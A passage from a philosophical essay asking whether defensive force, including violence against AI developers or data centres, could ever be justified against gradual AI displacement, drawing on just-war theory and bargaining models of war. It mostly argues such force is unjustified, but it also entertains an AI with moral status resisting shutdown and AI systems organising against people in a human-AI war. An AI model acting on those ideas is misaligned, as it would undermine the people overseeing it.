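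The second ground is planning, which covers the enemy with the diary. McMahan's real example is Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak, which Walzer also discussed. Iraq said the reactor was for electricity, which McMahan finds implausible in a country with so much oil. After Iran tried and failed to destroy it in September 1980, an official newspaper in Baghdad assured Iranians that it was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". Israel bombed the reactor before it was running, on a Sunday, when the French engineers building it were away. McMahan considers this a very strong case of legitimate prevention. He writes that the raid caused no casualties, which he considers important because it meant that no innocent person was a target. If the raid did kill anyone, the case is less clear than he suggests.

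Sabotaging an empty data centre at night is harder to justify than bombing the Osirak reactor on a Sunday, though a saboteur might compare the two. The reactor had few believable peaceful uses, and an Iraqi government newspaper had named the intended victim. Neither is true of a data centre that processes insurance claims.

The most disputed ground for liability is a bare intention. In a variant of the Paralysis Case, your enemy has made no plans but has decided to kill you once you are paralysed, and he tells you because he wants you to know who has beaten you. McMahan thinks the decision alone makes the enemy liable to defensive force, since it has greatly increased your risk of being murdered. Telling you only provides evidence of the decision. McMahan admits that this view is unorthodox and would rarely matter in practice, because nobody can observe an intention directly. He writes that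 with an infallible "intentionometer", the moral and legal status of preventive defence would be very different.

### The soldiers who would die

So a preventive war could be just in principle, but McMahan thinks almost none would be, because governments are much harder to predict than one man with a diary. Their leaders disagree with one another and respond to conflicting pressures. He invites anyone who doubts this to count how many predictions in last year's newspapers about the behaviour of states came true.

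Preventive war also mostly kills people who are not responsible for the threat. The people planning the future attack are politicians and senior officers, who are rarely practical targets. An army trying to prevent the attack would instead have to target soldiers who may not know about the plan, some of whom will have left the service before anyone carries it out. McMahan rejects much of Walzer's theory but agrees with him that most of these soldiers are doing nothing wrong.

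The fact that these soldiers would obey an order to attack is not enough to make them liable to be attacked. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s showed that most people will hurt a stranger if someone in authority tells them to, and we can't conclude that most people are liable to be attacked. McMahan takes more seriously the idea that volunteers share responsibility for whatever their government later plans, because they agreed in advance to obey. Even so, he thinks that conscripts who know nothing of the plan bear very little responsibility, and that soldiers who will have left before the attack bear none. The burden of justifying a preventive war is therefore, in his words, "very difficult – though not impossible– to meet".

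### Ferzan's defence of imminence

The legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan thinks that treating imminence as mere evidence leaves out what makes an act defensive. In *Defending Imminence*, she compares two versions of an English case from 1884. In the real case, Dudley and Stephens were tried for killing the cabin boy, Richard Parker, for food after twenty days in a lifeboat with almost nothing to eat. They may have needed to kill him to survive, but it wasn't self-defence, because he wasn't threatening them. In the other version, Parker lunges at Dudley with a knife. Dudley could then kill him in self-defence, even though the need to kill might be just as great in the real case.

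She adds a case about two friends who carry guns, one of whom is having an affair with the other's wife. He expects her to confess eventually, and he knows her husband is jealous and much quicker on the draw. If the right to self-defence began as soon as someone needed to act, he would be allowed to shoot his friend today, before the friend had found out about the affair or wished him any harm.

Ferzan concludes that imminence is the *actus reus* (guilty act) of aggression, the point at which the other side has started something. She argues that an intention is not enough, because it may be fleeting and people can abandon it. In her view, "Necessity is a limitation on the defender's right; it does not ground it." This is the clearest reply to the last-chance reading, which treats the need to act now as the ground for acting at all.

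Ferzan is less strict about timing than this suggests. In a case she takes from another scholar, two hikers are crossing a desert and have almost run out of water. One has repeatedly tried to kill the other, who now has a sprained ankle. The attacker walks past carrying a box of rat poison and vows to poison the next water hole once he has filled his own canteen. Ferzan thinks the injured hiker may use force immediately, and admits that the imminence requirement is sometimes too restrictive. She also thinks captives need not wait for an imminent attack, since captivity is a continuing wrong that can justify deadly force. She argues that the North Carolina courts overlooked this in the case of Judy Norman, who killed the husband who had abused her and forced her into prostitution.

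So Ferzan and McMahan agree about most cases that are likely to arise. Their clearest disagreement was over bare intention, and Ferzan later moved towards McMahan's view. *Culpable Aggression* (Ferzan 2012) holds that an aggressor is liable if he forms an intention to kill without justification or excuse and the defender can survive only by killing him. On either view, a person must have done something, if only in their own mind, before anyone may use defensive force against them.

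### Developers and their staff

The people who build advanced AI are among the best candidates for liability, since displacement could not happen without their work and many of them know about the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether knowingly taking a risk is enough to make someone liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car through no fault of hers and is about to kill someone. McMahan thinks she is liable, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk. Ferzan thinks she isn't, because liability requires blame. The philosopher Jonathan Quong also thinks she keeps her rights, since people benefit overall from a practice of careful driving. A developer who takes precautions and expects AI to cure diseases is perhaps in the driver's position, though one who ignores warnings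 from the company's own safety staff is in a worse position.

Developers can't always excuse themselves by saying that they only supply the tools and that employers and governments do the displacing. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison, and Andy shoots them at a victim. A few philosophers hold that only Andy is liable to be killed, but the women seem just as bad. A developer who supplied a ruler with automated police, knowing that he meant to make his people helpless, would be like Annika. A developer who sells claims software to an insurer is more like someone who sells arrows to an archery club.

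A company's unrelated misdeeds don't strengthen the case for using defensive force against it, just as tax fraud wouldn't strengthen the case against the captive's husband. In *Self-Defense and Culpability*, McMahan (2005) asks, "Culpability for what?" An AI company that has infringed copyrights or misled its customers should answer for that in court, but neither offence is the beginning of an attack on humanity. A hidden instruction that made its systems obey the company's owner even against the law would strengthen the case, because it could be a step towards taking power and would be evidence that someone intended to.

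Liability also depends on what else the defender could do. As McMahan argues in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, nobody can be liable to harm that is morally unnecessary. If a court order would stop a reckless developer, nobody may kill him to stop him.

Most of the people an attacker could reach would be even less responsible. A saboteur who blows up a data centre is likely to meet a security guard or an electrician. If the company's owner did have a secret plan, these workers would be like McMahan's unmobilised soldiers, who don't know what their superiors intend.

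### Firms, customers and the harmless torturers

Firms and customers who adopt AI each contribute very little to displacement. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case that might seem to show that they are all liable anyway. In McMahan's version, there are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that gives every victim a barely noticeable electric shock for eight hours. Each torturer's shock alone would at most annoy the victims, but together the shocks cause agony.

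McMahan thinks each of the torturers acts as wrongly as an ordinary torturer who inflicts the same agony on one person. He compares them with people who press the same kind of button but whose victims don't overlap, so that a million people each feel one tiny pain. The total pain is the same, but what the torturers do is much more serious because each of them knowingly adds to somebody's extreme suffering.

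How much harm a torturer is liable to depends on how many others the defender can stop. If she can stop only one, killing him would be disproportionate because the victims would hardly notice the difference, and even breaking his wrists might be too much. If she can only kill all thousand or none, McMahan thinks she may kill them all. If she can kill any number she likes, killing ten would relieve too little suffering to justify their deaths, and killing all thousand would be too many because the last few would do little harm once the rest were dead. He thinks the lowest permissible number may be under fifty, but doesn't claim to know exactly.

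Some philosophers hold instead that no torturer is ever liable to be killed, because none causes more than trivial pain. McMahan replies that ordinary torturers could then escape liability by rewiring their buttons so that each gave every victim a small shock. The encyclopedia also describes a case that counts against a general exemption for small contributions. A murderer holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers, each hoping for a share of a $20 reward, pour in a litre of water apiece. A hundred litres are enough to drown him, so no single helper makes any difference, but it seems plausible that the victim may kill one of them if he must to escape.

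So a firm can't excuse itself merely by saying that its share is tiny. The all-or-none case would support a mass attack on adopters if they were like the torturers, but they differ in most of the ways that matter. McMahan's torturers want their victims to suffer, and would lose nothing by leaving the button alone. The insurance company wants to stay in business, and may go bankrupt if it refuses. Most customers don't know they are contributing to anything. They are more like the man in another of the encyclopedia's cases, who makes a phone call without knowing that a terrorist has wired his phone to a bomb. McMahan does not consider him liable. Ignorance will be a weaker excuse if the evidence of displacement becomes strong and widely known, but knowingly doing a little harm for an understandable reason is still very different from torture.

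The people threatened by gradual displacement also contribute to it. A claims handler who has lost her job to software may ask a chatbot to help with her next job application, and her pension fund may hold shares in the company that made the chatbot. Suppose we change Parfit's case so that the thousand torturers are also the thousand victims, and each earns ten dollars for pressing his button. They all end up in agony, and each has contributed equally. McMahan's argument for killing the torturers relied on the victims being entirely innocent, which they no longer are. If contributing made them liable, each could kill the others in self-defence, but they would do much better to agree not to press the buttons.

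In reality, contributions are very unequal. A cloud computing company contributes far more than the claims handler, and a small child contributes nothing. McMahan thinks that when someone has to bear a burden, it should fall on those who are more responsible, so the child has a good claim that the company should bear it. But defending the child by force would make a real difference to her only if it stopped enough of the other contributors, and no attack on one company would do that.

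### Officials who delegate

An official who hands decisions to an AI system has duties that a private company does not have. If a minister lets an AI system decide who gets disability benefits, and nobody in the ministry can check its decisions, she has probably failed the people she serves, even if she meant well.

Someone who fails in a duty can become liable to more harm than the duty would have required them to bear. In the encyclopedia's example, Sally could easily pull a drowning man out of a river, but refuses because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. The man can save himself only by throwing a rock that knocks her in, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. She had no duty to give up a finger to rescue him, but some philosophers think she is now liable to lose it because she could have saved him so easily. On this view, a negligent minister could be liable to lose her office,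 or even her career, for the sake of restoring human control. The view does not imply that anyone may kill her, especially while parliament can dismiss her.

The verdict changes if the minister knows what the delegation is for. If she transfers the police to machines that obey one man, and does so because she wants him to rule without consent, she has joined his plan. Even if she never gives an order to shoot, planning is one of McMahan's grounds for liability to defensive force, and it applies to her as it does to him.

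### Whether an AI system can be liable

If an AI system is mere property, the question of liability doesn't arise, because a tool has no right that switching it off could violate. Switching it off attacks no one, although it may wrong the owner or a hospital that depends on it. Damage to property is much easier to justify than injury to a person, so switching off a system is very different from bombing the building that houses it, where somebody may be working.

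Some future AI systems might have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. They could also be dangerous without being at fault. In an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, quoted in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards you while you lie below with your leg in traction. The fat man will survive and you will be crushed to death, unless you raise your sun umbrella and impale him. An AI system whose developers trained it to take over people's work might resemble the falling man, since it didn't choose to become a threat.

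Most people think you may use the umbrella. Thomson agrees, because the man would otherwise violate your right not to be killed, whether or not he can help it. McMahan and the philosopher Michael Otsuka hold that he isn't liable, because he is no more responsible for the danger to you than a bystander is. Others say you may give your own life extra weight even though he isn't liable. But on that view he may do the same, and could use an umbrella on you if he had one. An AI system with moral status might, on the same view, be entitled to resist people trying to switch it off.

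But the falling man is about to kill someone, and most AI systems that displace people are not. A system that processes claims more cheaply than people do threatens their jobs. If it has moral status, destroying it to save those jobs would be as disproportionate as killing a human competitor.

Switching off an AI system may also not kill it. If engineers can store the system and run it again later, pausing it is more like quarantining the boy with the dangerous genes. People might then owe the system something in return, such as a promise to restart it once that is safe. Whether a long pause would harm the system, and how much, is as uncertain as whether it has moral status.

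A system could also be responsible for what it does. Otsuka's conditions for moral responsibility are a sound mind, control over one's actions, and awareness that they are dangerous. A system might meet them if it understood that it was making people helpless, could have refused, and carried on in secret. It would then be liable, as a human conspirator is. Its developers would share responsibility only if they knew or should have known what it was doing. A second copy that had taken no part in the scheme would have a fair claim to be innocent.

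### Liability on each path

On the unplanned path, then, nobody is liable to be killed for taking part in the displacement, although some people may be liable to lesser burdens. The encyclopedia mentions a broad sense of "liable" in which people can be liable to pay taxes without having done anything wrong. In this sense, firms that profit from automation may well be liable to compensate the people who lose by it and to accept limits on what they build.

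On the directed path, the planners and those who knowingly help them are liable to defensive force. This could include lethal force if their victims stood to lose their lives or fall into something close to slavery and had no other way to stop them. Their unwitting employees and customers would not be liable, so even a justified defender would have to aim much more narrowly than someone who attacked the industry.

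When gradual displacement ends in a seizure of power, the general and the soldiers who surround the parliament are liable to defensive force, as are any AI systems that knowingly choose to join them. The programmer who automated the army's supply trucks ten years earlier is not liable unless she knew what the automation was for.

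## Looking for the moment in a continuous decline

Even if we could name every conspirator, we would still need to know when force was allowed. In 1967 Israel could point to events that marked when the danger arose, such as the closure of the Straits of Tiran. Gradual displacement may involve no such events, or thousands of small ones, so that each year looks much like the one before. Lawyers and philosophers have several ideas that might still identify a date, but political scientists' models of war suggest that a side in slow decline may never reach a date when fighting makes sense.

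### The last chance to act

The most direct of these ideas is the last-chance reading, under which defence is due when further delay would make it impossible. Lawyers have adopted versions of it for attacks that give little warning. For example, a hostile state might hide a program in another country's power grid and trigger it years later in a fraction of a second. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, records the majority view among its experts that the victim could strike first during its "last feasible window of opportunity", even if that came long before the attack. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a government expecting a terrorist attack should ask, among other things, whether it would get another chance to stop it. The British government adopted his approach in 2017.

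These versions all assume an attacker. The Tallinn experts required the other side to be clearly committed to an armed attack, and Bethlehem wanted governments to consider the probability and scale of the attack. Governments would use the last chance to decide when to act against an enemy they had already identified. Using it to justify defensive action when there is no attacker is open to Ferzan's objection that necessity limits a right of defence but can't create one.

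In a slow decline, the deadline is also hard to find. Suppose an uprising would have a 60% chance of restoring human control this year, 58% next year and 56% the year after. The chance doesn't disappear in any particular year. Each year is the last chance to act at that year's odds, so people who want to fight can call any year the last chance, and people who want to wait can always answer that the odds will be almost as good a year later. The last chance has a definite date only if something abrupt is about to remove the means of defence, as the start-up of the reactor at Osirak would have done.

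### Certainty instead of timing

Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that timing should not matter. He imagines two states, Echoa and Echor. In one case, Echoa's intelligence gives a 5% chance that Echor will attack in three days; in the other, a 95% chance that it will attack in ten years. In both cases, Echoa can repel the attack only by striking immediately. Vergara thinks that a rule based on imminence would allow the strike against the unlikely attack and forbid the strike against the likely one, which seems backwards. He would call force pre-emptive when it answers a highly certain violation of rights, and preventive when it answers an uncertain one.

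Vergara explains the traditional rule as a case of what Derek Parfit called the bias towards the near, which is caring less about things because they are further off. Near events are usually more certain than distant ones, so imminence is a fairly good rough guide to certainty. He still rejects preventive force under his new definition. If there is only a 10% chance that a neighbour will invade, attacking it is reckless in the way drunk driving is, and the neighbour has not yet violated anyone's rights. Grabbing a knife and shouting threats is strong evidence that someone will attack, but merely buying a knife is weak evidence.

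Vergara is probably right that a date doesn't matter morally in itself, and McMahan's example of the enemy with the diary supports him. But Vergara's two cases don't show that only certainty matters, because in both of them Echoa must strike now or lose the ability to defend itself. If Echoa could wait nine years and still repel the attack, few people would let it strike today, even if the attack were 95% likely. His first case is also a little unfair to the traditional view. A 5% chance of an attack within three days is hardly an imminent attack, and Walzer would also require an intention and preparations.

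For people facing displacement, the harder question is what they would have to be certain of, which for Vergara is an unjustified violation of rights. A forecaster might be 95% sure that people will have lost control of events by 2050 but not at all sure that anyone will have violated their rights. Certainty can also grow as gradually as power declines, and Vergara doesn't say how much is enough. Vergara replies that defenders of imminence can't say exactly how soon is soon enough either, which is a fair answer to them but doesn't help someone who is looking for a date.

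In 1980 the British writer David Collingridge described a further difficulty, which applies to technology in general. Nobody can foresee a technology's harms well while it is still easy to change, and by the time the harms are plain, it has become hard to change. If AI displaces people slowly, they will have the most leverage when the evidence is weakest. By the time the forecast reaches 95%, they may no longer be able to act on it.

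### The point of no return

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. The point of no return is the moment when the last realistic means disappears. People could pass it while alive and prosperous, with no disaster to mark the date. Handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself take people past this point, because they may keep the right to overrule the systems, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement.

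This gives a clear definition of the moment, but people could easily miss it, because whether they can still recover depends on what would happen if they tried, and most of the time they aren't trying. A swimmer drifting out on a current feels no different when he passes the point from which he could swim back, and finds out only when he turns round. A tax office may believe for years that its staff could do the assessments by hand, until a court orders them to and they can't.

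The means of recovery are also likely to fail one at a time. Legislators might lose the ability to understand the laws they pass while courts could still order a company to switch its systems off. Later the courts might depend on the same systems. People pass the point of no return when the last of these means fails, but they can't know which one is last without testing the others. A failed test is also hard to interpret, since voters who reject a proposal to restore human control may have lost the ability to govern themselves or may just dislike the proposal.

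Measuring the decline might help, but nobody has a good way to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, restrain and interrupt them, but admit that there is no agreed measure of either. A widening gap doesn't prove that people have lost control, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. But even a steady gap may already be unsafe.

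Even a visible point of no return would not be a moment of attack. The point depends on what the people being displaced can still do, and they could lose the last of those abilities without anyone doing anything wrong. If only one engineer still knew how to run a country's power grid without AI, the country might pass the point of no return when she retired. Force would also come too late after that point, because if people still had a realistic chance of regaining control by fighting, they would not have passed it. The idea is therefore more useful as a warning to stay well short of the point than as a signal to start fighting.

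### Adding small attacks together

Under the accumulation-of-events doctrine in international law, a state may treat a series of incidents, each too small to count as an armed attack, as a single armed attack. Governments facing repeated cross-border raids have often invoked this doctrine, because otherwise an enemy could do unlimited damage by keeping each raid small.

The International Court of Justice has left room for the doctrine but has never relied on it to uphold a claim of self-defence. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the court said it had so little information about incursions from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica that it was difficult to decide whether they amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States defended its destruction of Iranian platforms in October 1987 by citing a missile strike on an American-flagged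 tanker and earlier incidents, including mine-laying and shots at its helicopters. The court answered that "even taken cumulatively" these did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States. Two years later, Uganda argued that it had sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of a series of rebel raids. The court replied that even if the raids could be added together, Uganda had not shown that the Congolese state was responsible for them.

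So the doctrine seems to require acts of force for which a single party is answerable. Adding such acts together can make them grave enough to justify defence, but it doesn't turn other kinds of act into force. An insurer replacing its claims handlers, a ministry automating its tax office and a farmer selling a field are three lawful acts by three parties, and a million more like them would not obviously amount to an armed attack.

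The law sometimes finds a wrong in a series of lawful acts. Investors speak of creeping expropriation when a government destroys the value of a business through many measures, such as new taxes, permits and inspections, without seizing it. In *Siemens v. Argentina* (2007), the arbitrators accepted that every step in such a process could be legal, and compared the last step to the straw that breaks the camel's back.

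The comparison still gives little support for using force. In creeping expropriation, one government takes all the steps, and the investor receives money, not a right to use force. The arbitrators also identify the step that completed the expropriation by looking back after the business has failed. If one company or government had taken most of the steps in a displacement, the people it displaced might have a good claim to compensation. They would have a claim to use force only if the steps also included force or a plan to make them helpless.

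### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a person who is ruined by a series of steps, none of which seems worth refusing. Doctors attach a device to his body that delivers a constant electric current. It has a thousand settings above zero, and the difference between adjacent settings is too small to feel. Each week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He has the same good reason to accept every week, because he gets richer and feels no worse. If he always accepts, he ends up in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to be back at zero.

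Slow displacement has much the same structure. Each handover of decisions to AI saves money or time and reduces human control by too little for anyone to notice. Anyone who objects to the next handover will struggle to say what is wrong with it, since it does no more harm than the last one.

Quinn argued that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it, even though going one step further will look better when he gets there. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman gave a different answer in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). They point out that he wants both to make money and to live reasonably free of pain. The second aim is vague, in that no single turn of the dial defeats it. Many ordinary projects are like this. Someone writing a book can take any one afternoon off and still finish it, but can't take every afternoon off.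 Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that we can't judge whether the self-torturer is acting rationally by looking at each choice separately. He has to stop in time to keep his life reasonably free of pain, but many settings would allow that, and he doesn't have to stop at any particular one.

If they are right, a society need not prove that the next handover would be a disaster before it stops handing decisions to AI. A parliament that had automated the tax office could reasonably refuse to automate the courts, even if the courts were no more important. This is a useful reply to people who demand a separate justification for every restriction.

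This reply is much weaker for someone who wants to know when to fight. The self-torturer controls his own dial, and stopping hurts nobody else. In displacement, other people turn the dial too, and many of them get the money while somebody else feels the pain. If a group picked the 400th step as its moment to resist by force, the firm that took that step could say it had done exactly what 399 others had done before it. People are free to choose an arbitrary point at which to stop themselves, but that doesn't make the next person to cross it an attacker. Whether people could change this by agreeing on a line in advance is a separate question.

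### Why a declining side might never fight

None of these ideas has produced a date so far, and there may be a deeper reason. Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both would always prefer some division to war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how they can fight anyway, even when both know all the facts. A rising side can offer generous terms today, but it can't commit to keeping them once it is stronger. The declining side may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

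We can work out how fast the decline has to be. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 1 each year. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, except for a share *d* that the war destroys for good. The declining side wins with probability *h*. It gives each year δ times the weight of the year before, so owning everything for ever is worth 1/(1−δ). Fighting now is therefore worth *h*(1−*d*)/(1−δ) to the declining side.

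If the declining side waits, the best it can hope for this year is to have everything, which is worth 1. From next year, the stronger rival needs to offer it only as much as a war would then bring. That is the same product as before, but with next year's lower chance of winning, and the declining side multiplies it by δ because it lies a year ahead. Fighting now is better if the value of war today is greater than these two amounts together. Dividing everything by (1−*d*)/(1−δ) gives a simple test:

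h(now) − δ · h(next) > (1−δ)/(1−d)

With δ at 0.9 and *d* at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or 0.125. Suppose the declining side has a 70% chance of winning now, which will fall to 68% next year. War now is worth 5.6. Waiting is worth up to 1 this year plus 4.9 later, so it is better to wait. Next year the side faces the same choice with a slightly lower chance of winning, and waits again. A fall of 2 percentage points a year is never enough to justify war, because the left-hand side is only 0.118 even when victory is certain. A fall of 5 points a year is enough only when *h*, the current chance of winning, is above 0.8.

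The result depends on who sets the terms after the shift. The calculation above assumes that the rising side sets them and leaves its rival with no more than it would get from a war. In Powell's example of preventive war, the declining side makes the offers and keeps whatever both sides save by not fighting. It then has more to gain from peace, so with the same numbers the threshold for fighting rises from 0.125 to 0.35. The table gives the fall in a single year that would make fighting worthwhile.

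| Chance of winning now | Fall needed if the rising side sets later terms | Fall needed if the declining side sets them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 points | 27.8 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 8.3 points | 33.3 points |
| 20% | 11.7 points | No fall is large enough |

On either assumption, the weaker a side already is, the steeper the next fall has to be to justify fighting. So if the decline is steady, the reason to fight is strongest at the beginning and weakens as the danger grows, which is the opposite of what the last-chance reading suggests.

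### Losing everything in slices

In Powell's example, power shifts for outside reasons, such as faster economic growth. In displacement, concessions also make the other side stronger, because each decision people hand over leaves them less able to take back the others. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this with two states dividing territory, where the land a state holds this year determines its chance of winning a war next year.

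Fearon proves that the weaker state never fights, even though it knows that each concession leads to another, provided that its power changes smoothly with its territory, the land can be divided as finely as anyone likes, and neither side enjoys taking risks. Each year the stronger state takes a slice just small enough that the weaker state is better off not fighting. In his simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, this continues until the weaker state no longer exists. If δ is 0.9 and a war would do the weaker state harm equal to two years' worth of benefits from all the territory, each slice is 2% of the land. A weaker state that starts with half the land is gone after 25 years, and it would not have done better to fight in any of them.

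Slice-by-slice concessions don't always continue until nothing is left. Fearon finds that they tend towards a stable division if a small state can still defend itself well, because giving up land then reduces its power only slightly. If a little land makes a large difference in war, the side that starts out stronger eventually takes all or nearly all the land. Displacement by AI might likewise stop before it is complete if the last few workers AI can't replace could still bring an economy to a halt.

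In Fearon's model, war becomes possible when power changes in jumps. He imagines a river between two capitals, where each state can defend its own bank but loses everything once the enemy has crossed. A state might fight over a small strip of land if losing it would open the way to the capital. Powell agrees that jumps are dangerous but thinks they may need to be large. If war destroys a fifth of what the sides are dividing, and the state that must make concessions also sets the terms, its chance of winning would have to drop by at least 25 percentage points in a single jump for war to become possible.

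This fits some history. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a summary on Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts Japan and Germany's fast growth in the 1980s, which the United States never treated as a security threat, with an Iranian decision to acquire nuclear weapons, which would abruptly change the balance of power.

### What patience changes

The finding that slow decline gives no reason to fight depends heavily on the discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9 a year, people give an event 25 years away only about 7% of the weight they would give it today. But many people who worry about displacement are thinking of their grandchildren, which suggests a higher δ. If δ is 0.99, the weight is about 78% and the threshold in the first calculation falls to 0.0125, so a decline of 2 points a year gives the declining side a reason to fight whatever its chance of winning.

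Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that looking only one year ahead can also be misleading. Slow shifts can cause a war if they persist for long enough, and the war may come only after a delay. Suppose δ is 0.99 and everything the two sides are dividing is worth 100. The declining side has a 90% chance of winning a war now, and this falls by 2 points a year until it reaches zero after 45 years. Fighting now would bring the declining side 72. If peace lasts, the rising side can count on about 51 by fighting after 45 years, even if it gets nothing until then. Together these exceed 100, so no peaceful arrangement can satisfy both sides, although no single year's fall is enough to cause a war if the declining side sets the terms.

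So patient people may have a reason to fight a slow decline. But in the first calculation, if the decline is steady, they have that reason from the first year, and nothing happens later to make another year the right time to fight.

Powell adds a reason for war that requires no shift in power. A country may be able to deter its enemy for ever, but find that paying for deterrence year after year costs more than a war would. In 1953 President Eisenhower, worried about the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union, wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The United States would have chosen that moment itself, rather than responding to a Soviet act, but it never chose one. Keeping people in charge of work that AI could do more cheaply would also be a continuing expense, and someone might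 be tempted to end it with one decisive blow.

### Prudence and permission

All of this concerns only prudence, meaning what would serve a side's interests. The formula has no term for what a side is permitted to do or who is in the right. American slaveholders in 1860 expected their power within the Union to shrink as new free states joined, and many wanted to leave before they became too weak to do so. The model can explain their haste, but they had no right to what they were defending. Finland had every right to resist the Soviet invasion of 1939, but Fearon's model doesn't easily explain why it did. He mentions it among the small states that fought when they could expect to lose.

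A prudential reason to fight a rising power is the same as the reason for a preventive war, so all the objections to preventive war apply to it. The model is more useful for testing claims that the time to fight has come. Anyone who appeals to declining odds should be able to say how fast the odds are falling, how much a war would destroy, and how much weight they give the future. Even good answers would show only that fighting might be advantageous.

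### Sudden jumps in AI power

A slow decline could become sudden. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that war between people and AI systems is fairly likely, partly because he expects AI to gain power in jumps. His argument is about systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants.

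AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, which by itself would produce a steady shift in power. But Goldstein points to studies in which a model could not do a task at all until it reached a certain size, and then did it well. He also expects AI systems to help improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this has already begun. A fast shift is dangerous partly because it leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an agreement. Some agreements would themselves shift power abruptly. Accepting an off-switch would make AI systems much weaker at once, and letting them improve themselves without limit would do the same to people.

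The evidence for jumps is weaker than it looks. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that is improving steadily will seem to go suddenly from failing to passing. A jump in test scores also need not mean a jump in the chance of winning a war, and Goldstein himself stresses that there is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice exam into odds of victory.

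That uncertainty is itself dangerous. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and people think they have an 80% chance of winning while the AI systems think people have a 40% chance. People would expect 64% of the original total from a war, and the AI systems would expect 48%. Those shares add up to 112%, so no offer could satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely, because the two sides would never have fought before and many people would find it hard to take AI seriously as an opponent. A mistake about who was stronger could start a war even without a shift in power.

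It is also doubtful whether AI systems would form a single side. The model needs two parties that can each accept an offer and keep to it, but today's systems belong to rival companies and work for millions of different customers. Goldstein answers that they might learn to act together, first by striking against firms that use them, then by pooling money, and eventually by setting up something like a police force. He adds that they could wage a civil or guerrilla war without a government. This is possible, but AI systems that had organised themselves against people would be strong evidence of directed displacement. In his suggestions for preventing war, Goldstein also acknowledges that AI systems might fail to organise. He proposes building systems that think in very different ways, to make coordination harder, and giving them ties to particular countries.

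The model does not apply to unplanned displacement, which has no opposing sides. The insurance company, its software supplier and its customers are not waiting for terms, and none of them could surrender on behalf of the others. People are not a single side either, since some own the companies that gain. *h* therefore has no clear meaning. A group that claimed a 60% chance of winning would have to say whom it expected to defeat and who would then hand back control.

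## Fixing a trigger in advance

If no moment in a slow decline stands out as the time to act, people can choose one in advance. Governments do this when they agree to limit their weapons, and Walzer thinks breaking such a limit can turn an ordinary arms race into a threat. A navy's thirtieth warship is much like its twenty-ninth, but neighbouring countries have good reason to worry about it if the government promised them it would stop at twenty-nine.

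### What a broken limit reveals

A limit that the parties have agreed in advance works by changing who is likely to cross it. Suppose one AI developer in twenty secretly wants to make people helpless, and that hostile and ordinary developers are equally likely to run systems that no human can interrupt, because interruptions cost money. If we see a developer do this, we learn nothing about its aims, and the chance that it is hostile stays at 5%. Now suppose all the developers agree to keep their systems interruptible and to pay heavy fines if they don't. Perhaps 10% of the ordinary developers will still break the rule, out of greed or carelessness, along with 60% of the hostile ones. The chance that a rule-breaker is hostile then rises to 24%.

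The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A 24% chance, nearly five times the original, would be a good reason to send inspectors. But anyone who attacked every rule-breaker would be wrong about three times in four. Breaking a limit is evidence of intent, although it doesn't make the step itself an attack.

The Rhineland crisis of 1936 is an example of a trigger fixed in advance. The Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from the Rhineland, the part of Germany nearest France and Belgium, and Article 44 made any breach a hostile act. Germany accepted the ban again, this time voluntarily, at Locarno in 1925. When Hitler sent soldiers in on 7 March 1936, they harmed nobody in France. Without the treaties he would only have been moving his army around his own country, but because of them the march was a strong sign of what he intended. France and Britain still did not fight, and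 the British politician Lord Lothian remarked that the Germans were only going into their own back garden. The formal limit did not guarantee that people would agree on what crossing it meant, or do anything about it.

Others also have to accept the limit. A householder can't turn passers-by into burglars by announcing that he will treat anyone on the pavement as one. Israel's warnings about the Straits of Tiran carried weight because other countries already accepted that the straits were open. If a group announces that it will treat the next automated ministry as an attack, we learn when the group means to fight, but the announcement doesn't make automating the ministry an attack.

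### Conspicuous places to stop

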